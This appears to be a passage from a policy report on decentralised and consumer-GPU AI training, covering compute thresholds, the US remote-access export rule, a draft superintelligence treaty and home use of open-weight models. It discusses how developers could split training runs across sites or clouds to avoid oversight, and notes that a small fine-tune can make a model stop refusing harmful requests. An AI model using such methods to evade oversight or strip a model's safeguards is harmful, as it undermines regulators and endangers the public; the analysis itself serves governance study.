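Google's work is aimed at its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets sites train without waiting for each other. Each site sends its changes to a central program, which merges those that arrive within a short window and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a system with eight sites spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. In tests up to 9 billion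 parameters, the models performed as well as those trained the ordinary way. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are 30 to 80 times faster than the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI assumes.

### The Pluralis run on consumer cards

The best evidence about consumer cards comes from Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Of the 330 machines that outside contributors supplied, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090. The rest had professional cards or the L40S, a data-centre card.

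Even so, many of these machines were probably not gaming computers. Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 GB of system memory, about ten times as much as a well-equipped gaming computer, and downloaded at 703 megabits per second. These figures suggest that many were servers fitted with gaming cards, and some may have been rented.

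Pluralis also did much of the work itself. Its machines held the first and last parts of the model, and those machines alone accounted for 30% of the run's rated computing power. It also added four machines to each of the five parts in between. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the parameters, because a contributor who left mid-exchange could have disrupted it for everyone else.

For each unit of rated computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. Avraham and colleagues also found that the model's training error was only slightly higher than that of a shorter run on an ordinary cluster. Because both runs used the same compression, this comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines and mixed hardware, and doesn't measure the compression's effect on training error.

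### What limits consumer cards

Memory is the first obstacle. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, which a model of about 2 billion parameters would fill, leaving no room for the intermediate results of training. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,150 GB. DiLoCo requires a full copy of the model at every site, which is why each Covenant-72B contributor needed eight B200s.

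Pluralis avoided this requirement by dividing its model into seven stages and giving each card only one. It also moved the running averages to the computer's ordinary memory. The difficulty with this approach is the traffic between stages. For each sequence of 4,096 tokens, a stage has to pass on 5,120 numbers per token:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

That transfer would take 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis therefore restricted the model's design so that about a hundredth of the numbers are enough to reconstruct the rest exactly, which cuts the time to about 0.03 seconds. The restriction leaves the model with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters, compared with about 12 billion without it. Every 20 steps, cards that held the same stage averaged, in the background, a random 5% of their parameters.

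In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) try to eliminate the traffic between stages during training. Normally, a layer in the middle of a model has no target of its own and can learn only from corrections passed back by later layers. BlockTrain gives each block of layers the correct answer with random noise added, and trains the block to remove the noise. Each block specialises in a different amount of noise. To produce text, the blocks run one after another, starting from pure noise and ending with an answer.

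A machine then needs enough memory for only one block. In a test on Wikipedia text, a model with three blocks reached a prediction error of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training, and each machine used only a few gigabytes of graphics memory. The result is promising but preliminary, because the model was small and processed text one byte at a time, and the tests with several machines used A100 data-centre chips.

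Slow connections are a less absolute barrier than limited memory. At 60 megabits per second, uploading Covenant-72B's 2 GB of changes would take a little over four minutes per round. Downloads are the greater problem because they grow with the number of participants. With 1,000 sites, each would have to download about 2,000 GB per round, which would take almost nine hours at 500 megabits per second. A large network therefore has to average changes in small groups or through fast servers.

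Researchers are working on the first option. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine exchanges fewer values with more partners, which limits how much quality drops as the number of copies grows. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact averaging with an approximate version that tolerates delays and failed connections. It tests this method on models with up to about a billion parameters.

Volunteers also come and go. Pluralis recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures, or roughly one departure every hour and a half. A new machine usually had to download an out-of-date copy of its stage and follow the run for 500 steps before its work counted. Each step took about 49 seconds, so catching up took almost seven hours. A gaming computer lent for eight hours overnight would have contributed about one hour of useful work.

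Training can tolerate some late or missing updates. In Toth and Oprisa's simulations, model quality barely changed when 86% of updates arrived in time, but it fell sharply when fewer than about 60% did. Waiting longer for slow machines raised participation but slowed training.

The last limit comes from averaging many copies. Epoch AI draws on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If the loss kept growing at that rate, the factor for 10,000 copies would be:

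1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) ≈ 6

This extrapolates far beyond eight copies, so it is only a rough guide. The original DiLoCo experiments also showed diminishing returns. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 copies and 14.96 with 64, despite four times the total compute. Dividing a model among several cards reduces the problem, because the same number of cards then holds fewer copies. Pluralis had only about 8 to 16 copies of each stage.

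Some work after the initial training suits scattered machines better. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Separate machines can write the answers using a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that wrote answers did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, for reasons that remain unclear.

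Joint fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) is also becoming practical. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports matching the results of uncompressed training at more than 40 times the speed over slow links. Both kinds of work start from a model that someone else has already paid to train.

### Distance from the legal thresholds

The table shows how many times more compute each run would have needed to reach the main legal thresholds and to match Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a compute estimate.

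| Line or run | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Multiple of Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological data (revoked) | 10^23 | 0.2 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 21 | 325 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 210 | 3,250 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

Covenant-72B's training compute was well below the general thresholds but almost five times the old US threshold for biological models. That threshold would not have applied to Covenant-72B, which was a general language model, but a group with similar resources could have trained a biological model above the threshold without putting all its chips in one place.

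The consumer-card run was much further from the EU threshold. At the rate it achieved, the Pluralis network would take about 36 years to reach that threshold. Pluralis deliberately kept the network small, admitting about 60 contributors at a time although more than 600 tried to join. A network about 36 times as large would reach the threshold in one year if efficiency didn't fall as it grew.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely this decade, because organisers would struggle to gather enough hardware. It judged how large decentralised runs could become by looking at two existing networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home's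 peak capacity would have been enough to pass the EU threshold. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware would support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

If the largest internet training runs grow 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, they would pass the EU threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the end of that year. Growth may already be slower, since Covenant-72B falls within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for the largest decentralised runs up to December 2025. Companies in the field have also missed ambitious targets. Kryś and colleagues reported in July 2025 that start-ups had raised about $145 million and hoped to train models as capable as OpenAI's o3 by the end of the year, but the largest run since then produced a model comparable to Llama 2.

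### Splitting a run to avoid oversight

Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training makes compute structuring easier. A developer could split a run into several parallel parts and rent compute for each from a different cloud company. Each company would see only a moderately large customer. To recognise the parts as one run, the companies would have to share customer information, which they don't routinely do.

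Splitting a run doesn't change its legal status under a rule that counts total training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is subject to the same EU requirements whether the training happens at one site or across ten. But the regulator loses a cloud company or data centre that could notice if the developer failed to report.

Rules based on the size of a cluster are easier to avoid. The revoked US order required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s would have been well below that reporting threshold, but ten such sites running at 30% of their rated speed could together reach California's training threshold in about 40 days. Satellites could probably find sites of that size, since each would draw about 10 megawatts. They could not find 5,000 gaming cards in 5,000 different homes, although those cards would need a year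 to reach the EU threshold even if slow connections didn't delay them.

Sceptics reply that serious developers have little reason to train this way. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researcher Ege Erdil calls training a frontier model on ordinary computers almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Training across several small data centres is more realistic, according to the article. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid internet training because they can afford more efficient data centres. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent, and expect export controls on chips to remain relevant.

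Whether a central cluster is cheaper depends on the size of the run. Based on IAPS's estimate of performance per dollar, consumer cards running at the 63% efficiency that Pluralis achieved would still deliver about two to four times as much compute for the money as data-centre chips. If averaging thousands of copies of the model increased the necessary compute fivefold, the consumer cards would cost more for the same result. At the training speeds assumed earlier, an RTX 5090 also uses about four times as much energy per operation as an H100. Volunteers may accept the electricity cost if each pays only a small part of it, but a company running thousands of cards would have to pay all of it.

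The sceptics' case is therefore strong for frontier models, where evaders would need enormous amounts of hardware and would end up with a worse model. It is weaker for a developer who only wants to cross a fixed threshold unnoticed and will pay two or three times the normal price. Small networks can also do more as the compute needed for a given ability falls, even if they never catch up with the largest companies.

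For now, regulators would still have an operator to approach. Pluralis ran a central service that controlled who could join its network and could remove participants by refusing to renew their credentials. Covenant-72B depended on a validator and on storage from the internet company Cloudflare. An order to either project's operator could have stopped or seriously disrupted its training run.

Training networks may not always have a central operator, because some developers want to remove it. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralised yet, but that full decentralisation was a stated goal. In such a network, the participants' machines would admit newcomers, check contributions and replace members who left. The EU and California place their obligations on a model's developer, and it is unclear who would count as the developer if thousands of people had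 each supplied one graphics card.

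## Counting many small holdings as one: the US remote-access rule and a proposed treaty

If nobody clearly counts as the developer of a scattered training run, a regulator can try to add up the hardware instead. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does this for rented computing power, totalling what foreign data centres supply to Chinese companies. A proposed treaty would go further by counting almost any chips that work together, including gaming cards.

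### The limit on rented computing power

US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the fastest chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that a company selling computing capacity exports nothing, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to customers in China. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

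An exporter now needs a licence to send listed chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' TPP ratings). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The table converts the limit into chips, using National Law Review's figures for the two data-centre chips.

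| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |

The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import in a year without a licence. It still leaves room for serious AI development, because it restricts speed and not the total amount of work. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the chips would do:

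750,000 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP per year

That is about twice the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and 70% of the EU threshold. The same total in RTX 5090s would yield only about half as much, because the card trains at about half the speed that BIS counts.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips among several sites. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites that "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Digital links count, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable. If one company ran three such sites and each gave Chinese customers 5 million TPP, the total would be 15 million and the company's suppliers would need licences.

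The result is less clear if three unrelated companies own the sites. A customer could link them in practice by dividing one project among them, but each company would see only its own 5 million. The definition is about how data centres work together, and it is uncertain whether BIS would apply it to a connection made only by the customer. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate hardware.

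Data centres that were above the limit before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS decides applications case by case.

### What suppliers have to find out

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects suppliers to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, even indirectly. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

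Card owners can ignore attestation and location checks without penalty, but a data centre that doesn't reply to its supplier may lose access to new chips. But the supplier's check depends on accurate customer records, and Chinese buyers have used companies with opaque ownership before.

A second article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that access through an intermediary also counts towards the rule's limit. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence may be needed even when someone else rents the chips to train a model for a company from a listed country.

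Chips can come under the rule years after their export. Suppose a data centre in Thailand has 3,000 H100s and serves only local banks. If it began renting 800 of them to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips had not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the licence requirement applies to whoever has the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. Suppliers must warn customers of the requirement at the time of sale.

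BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. US law lets it control exports and transfers of a "commodity, software or technology". Before the rule came out, Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argued that restricting remote access would depart from long-standing policy. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the bill passed the House, but it has not become law.

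The new rule avoids part of the problem by requiring a licence for the chips rather than the rental service. That reasoning is weaker for data centres that already have their chips than for new sales. WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS says a 2023 control already required a licence when a company from a listed country was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable, so a court may eventually have to decide.

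### Gaming cards and rented home computers

The rule covers the fastest gaming cards because its list includes the main export category for AI chips, to which the Bureau of Industry and Security added gaming cards above the 4,800 threshold in 2023. A supplier can normally send RTX 5090s to Germany without a US licence, but it would need one if it knew that a German data centre was going to rent 1,790 of them to Chinese companies. The notice procedure for gaming cards wouldn't remove this requirement, because the new control allows no licence exceptions.

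Slower gaming cards, such as the RTX 5080, are not on the list. A foreign data centre could therefore rent any number of them to Chinese companies without a licence.

The rule is harder to apply to home computers. Online marketplaces let people rent out their graphics cards by the hour, and a Chinese company could in principle rent 2,000 RTX 5090s in 2,000 homes this way. Together these cards would exceed the limit, but the rule applies to access that a data centre provides. The law firms quote a definition of linked data centres but not of "data center" itself. In ordinary usage a home with one gaming computer isn't a data centre, and connecting 2,000 such homes doesn't clearly make them linked data centres.

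It would also be hard to say who had broken the rule. The owner of one RTX 5090 supplies less than 0.06% of the limit and can't see what the customer rents from other people. The marketplace's operator can see the total, but it doesn't possess the cards and may never have exported one. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover such a marketplace, unless the cards are in server racks.

The rule does not cover computers inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. The table shows how the rule would probably apply to several groups of cards if Chinese companies rented all of them.

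| Cards | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| 2,000 RTX 5090s in one foreign data centre | Yes |
| 2,000 RTX 5090s in two foreign data centres that operate as one | Yes |
| 2,000 RTX 5090s in 2,000 foreign homes | Probably not |
| 10,000 RTX 5080s in one foreign data centre | No |
| 2,000 RTX 5090s in a US data centre | No |

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it could still clarify how the rule applies to home computers. A definition based on the customer's total would work better for marketplaces than one based on buildings. The marketplace company already has the necessary figures, because it bills each customer for the hours and cards used.

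### What cloud records can show

The rule depends mainly on who the customer is. A cloud company would record the customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari compares these checks to the ones banks carry out. They are easy for one company to do, but a customer it turns away can go to another.

Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would issue a warning when a customer's total use reached a set fraction of a compute threshold. They could do this from billing records, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 30% of its rated speed, an H100 does about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the EU threshold corresponds to about 9.3 million H100-hours. A warning at 10% of that threshold would come after a customer had used 1,000 H100s for 39 days. If the customer spread the same run evenly over 20 cloud companies, none of them would reach the warning level.

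Cloud companies could also try to recognise training from how their machines behave. Ansari reports that programs trained on records from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The programs used the cluster's power consumption and network traffic, and each chip's processor and memory use. The proportion of multiply-accumulate operations in a chip's work is another possible signal.

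The 95% figure applies to cooperative customers. Accuracy falls when customers divide their training among several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the method in clouds when customers disguise their training. The single-chip tests described earlier suggest that disguise could lower accuracy a great deal. The 95% figure is also an overall accuracy, so it doesn't separate missed training runs from false alarms.

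Detecting training would be more useful for enforcing compute thresholds than for enforcing the BIS rule, which counts access to chips whatever the customer does with them. The rule makes one exception, for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Companies train many of these systems on the same chips they use to train chatbots, so a program that detected training wouldn't show whether the exception applied. The cloud company would have to rely on the customer's description or examine what the customer was running.

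### A treaty line at 16 H100s

The proposed treaty counts chips wherever they are, so it doesn't have to define a data centre. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The drafters acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

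Under the draft, owners would have to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The rule covers any chips that could be used to train or run AI because, according to the draft, there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. It therefore doesn't exempt gaming cards, whereas the US export rules do.

The draft expresses the line both as 15,824 trillion operations a second and as 253,184 TPP. The two figures are equivalent for an H100 but give different results for an RTX 5090:

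15,824 / 210 ≈ 75 cards, by training speed

253,184 / 6,704 ≈ 38 cards, by TPP

A final treaty would have to specify which figure applies to gaming cards. The drafters justify the threshold partly by its cost, noting that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that few individuals own so many. Depending on the figure used, 75 or 38 RTX 5090s would reach the threshold, at a cost of $150,000 or $76,000 if each card costs $2,000. Hobbyists would still rarely own that many, but a small animation studio might.

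The treaty would also restrict training runs. The table converts the treaty's training thresholds using the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP a year for an RTX 5090.

| Treaty threshold | FLOP | RTX 5090 card-years |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval above this | 10^22 | 5 |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10^23 | 50 |
| Ban on training a new model | 10^24 | 500 |

The drafters chose the hardware cutoff to fit these thresholds. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster could complete small training runs but would struggle to complete a banned one.

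Several small clusters working together could reach the banned level of training sooner, which the draft treaty tries to prevent by law. Owners may keep groups of chips below the threshold outside declared facilities, but they may not combine or network them into a group above it, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. On paper, 100 homes with one RTX 5090 each would count as one cluster if their owners used the cards to train a model together.

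The approval process would be a more immediate obstacle for such a group. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B were both in this range, and neither was trained at a single facility. Unless the coalition changed it, the procedure would in effect ban internet training runs of this size, even if the organisers were willing to cooperate.

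Finding the clusters is harder than defining them. The drafters expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because lower thresholds would be increasingly impractical to enforce, but they would let the coalition reduce it to 8.

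### Rahman's finding and remedies

Rahman simulated a well-funded developer who kept each site below the treaty's limit, and found that a training run spread across many such sites could still exceed every legal threshold, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments, so the finding that evasion is possible is more reliable than the exact costs. Rahman works at the same institute as the treaty's drafters and presents the proposed remedies partly as improvements to the draft.

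The table gives Rahman's ratings of six measures. Rahman recommends the first four.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on high-bandwidth memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
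| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Capping internet speeds would harm everyone with a broadband connection, and monitoring traffic would reveal little because most of it is encrypted.

A registry would record who owns each chip, when it changes hands and when it goes out of use. It would be particularly useful against scattered training, which wastes some of its computation and so needs more chips than training in one place. If the registry covered most of the world's chips, a developer would find it hard to collect enough unregistered ones. Location checks would also help, because it would be a warning if many chips stopped responding. However, a developer could still combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

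The treaty would create a version of such a registry for clusters above its size threshold. Governments would have 120 days to submit a list of chips with their locations and serial numbers, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until officials certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. This would restrict the workshops that rebuild gaming cards, and China, as one of the treaty's leading members, would have to enforce the restriction.

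For smaller holdings, governments would only have to make reasonable efforts under the draft to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Measured by TPP, a sale of three RTX 5090s would exceed that threshold. A shop could record such purchases fairly easily, but its records would miss anyone who bought cards one at a time or second-hand. The drafters considered registering every chip above that size but decided against it because they expect few powerful chips to remain outside registered clusters. That expectation is reasonable for H100s but would not hold for gaming cards, most of which are in private homes and individually below one H100-equivalent.

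Rewards for whistleblowers would work with existing hardware. A developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports of financial crimes. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme at BIS for illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

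The bill would pay for the rewards out of fines, protect whistleblowers from retaliation and require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It covers exports but not training, so Rahman suggests a parallel programme for illegal training runs. If such a programme used the same percentages, the maximum penalty of $1 million under California's SB 53 would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. That could persuade a technician to come forward, but persuading a well-paid engineer might require larger penalties. Whistleblowers can do little about secret government projects abroad, where they may face prison and have no safe way to collect a reward.

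Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year on each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Finding one training site could provide evidence of the others, but the network may be able to continue training without that site, so inspectors would need to visit suspected sites at the same time.

Rahman also recommends ordinary financial investigation. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules, and investigators could look for the same pattern in hardware purchases. This is one of the few methods that would work equally well for gaming cards, because buying thousands of cards leaves payment and delivery records even if the cards send no reports.

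### The memory limit and ordinary graphics cards

Rahman also proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the treaty's threshold. Some older data-centre chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which makes them useful for training large models at small sites. Rahman estimates that the memory threshold would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and require about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model.

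The limit would not apply to gaming cards, because they use ordinary graphics memory. This is partly deliberate, as Rahman wants to spare film studios' render farms. But 27 RTX 4090s or 4090Ds, each rebuilt with 48 GB, would hold 1,296 GB in total, slightly more than the limit, and the 4090Ds together would have only half the computing power that requires registration.

The treaty's current draft also includes a limit of 1,280 GB, but applies it to "accelerator memory" without specifying a type. If that term includes graphics memory, the limit would cover the rebuilt cards and many ordinary ones. The table compares five examples with the treaty's two limits, using Nvidia's published specifications for unmodified cards. The RTX 3090 is a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory.

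| Owner and cards | Graphics memory | Share of memory limit | Share of compute limit, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with 4 RTX 5090s | 128 GB | 10% | 11% |
| Laboratory with 20 RTX 4090s | 480 GB | 38% | 42% |
| AI company with 27 rebuilt 4090Ds | 1,296 GB | 101% | 50% |
| Studio with 60 RTX 3090s | 1,440 GB | 113% | 54% |
| Studio with 60 RTX 4090s | 1,440 GB | 113% | 125% |

Counting graphics memory would barely affect hobbyists. It would mostly extend the registration requirement to studios and larger laboratories with older cards. The studio with 60 RTX 3090s looks much like the AI company on paper. The studio with RTX 4090s would have to register anyway because of its computing power.

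Including the 27 rebuilt cards brings little benefit if they are the only ones. If their top speed is half what their TPP implies and they average 30% of that, they would do about 4 × 10^22 FLOP a year and take roughly 27 years to reach the treaty's ban. Their slow links would also make their memory less useful for training a large model. Leaving such cards out matters mainly if a developer has dozens of such sites, in which case purchase records and whistleblowers would have a fair chance of revealing the network.

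The burden depends on what registration involves. The drafters suggest that owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. They consider this acceptable because many companies already rent computing power this way. Moving the chips would be much harder for a studio whose artists have the cards in their own workstations, or for a laboratory that connects them to scientific instruments.

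A lighter duty would suit these owners better. They could declare once a year how many cards they have and what they use them for, and accept an occasional visit. Inspectors would then know which large groups of gaming cards had an ordinary use, and the treaty could require monitored facilities only for owners who use their cards to train AI.

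## Running and adapting downloaded models at home

A register of large holdings would leave out someone with a single gaming card, and training thresholds don't cover that person either. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on a home computer. The developer did the large computation before releasing the model, so any legal duty triggered by that computation fell on the developer. Running or adapting the model afterwards takes far less computation.

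### What fits on one card

Memory usually limits which models people can run at home. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, almost twice what an RTX 5090 has. Home users therefore tend to download a compressed version with about 4 bits (0.5 bytes) per parameter, which in theory takes up 15 GB. Epoch AI assumes slightly more, 0.54 bytes per parameter, and adds memory for the text the model is working on and for the software that runs it. The table applies those assumptions to the 30-billion-parameter model.

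| | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 60 GB | 16 GB |
| Working memory for about 8,000 tokens | 7 GB | 7 GB |
| Software | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Total | 69 GB | 25 GB |
| Fits on a 24 GB card? | No | Just too large |
| Fits on a 32 GB card? | No | Yes |

Epoch AI estimates that an RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 up to about 40 billion. On the same assumptions, a 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB of memory could hold about 70 billion.

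These limits are a little generous. Models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens at a time, which raises the working memory to about 16 GB and the total to 34 GB. The example model would then not fit on an RTX 5090 unless the owner compressed the working memory too.

Compressing the parameters reduces quality slightly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss from compression to 4 bits at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The best model of about this size scored 46 on the index.

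### How little compute it takes

Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 6 × 10^10 FLOP for the example model. Someone who generated a million tokens a day would use about 2 × 10^19 FLOP a year and would take about 450,000 years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Fine-tuning takes more work per token, but usually on a small amount of text. Suppose the owner trains the model three times over on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 30 million tokens:

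6 × 30 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the EU threshold. An RTX 5090 would finish in about a day at the training speed assumed earlier.

Adjusting every parameter would require about 480 GB of memory, so home users normally leave the compressed parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. This method can fit on a 32 GB graphics card if the training examples are short, and it needs up to a third less arithmetic than adjusting them all. A run of this size is enough to teach a model a writing style or a company's terminology, and it can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

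The original developer may not have reached the threshold either. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Small models can still be very capable, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model then benefits from the computation used to train the larger one, which its own total doesn't include.

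### How far single-card models lag

The best measurement for consumer cards comes from Epoch AI, which found in August 2025 that the leading open models that fit on one gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It included models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to the best scores of these models and another to the best scores overall, and averaged the time between the two lines.

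| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag in practical use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The LM Arena result also suggests a longer lag.

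More recent evidence is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists Epoch's measurements with their dates, has no newer figure for consumer cards. Small models have continued to improve, however. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the 15 GB version of Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 in May 2026, one point behind the best open model that could run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Two years earlier, the best model for such a laptop had scored 10.

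The best models overall have improved too. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In that report, the best open model that fitted on one graphics processor scored 40 on a later version of the index, 23 points below the top model. This category isn't limited to models that fit on gaming cards, since one of Tom's Hardware's examples needs 180 GB of memory. The gap for gaming cards is therefore probably at least 23 points, but the report doesn't convert it into months.

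A reasonable guess is that a gaming card in December 2026 could run models about as good as the best models of December 2025 to June 2026. This assumes models that run on gaming cards still trail the best models by six to twelve months, as they did in 2025.

The shorter lags in news reports refer to the largest open-weight models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for these between January and May 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who used one fixed version of an index so that scoring changes would not affect the results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

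Few people could run these models at home. The parameters of Kimi K3, an earlier version, take up about 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s. Most users have to rent servers, so a cloud company can at least identify them.

### What EU and US law covers

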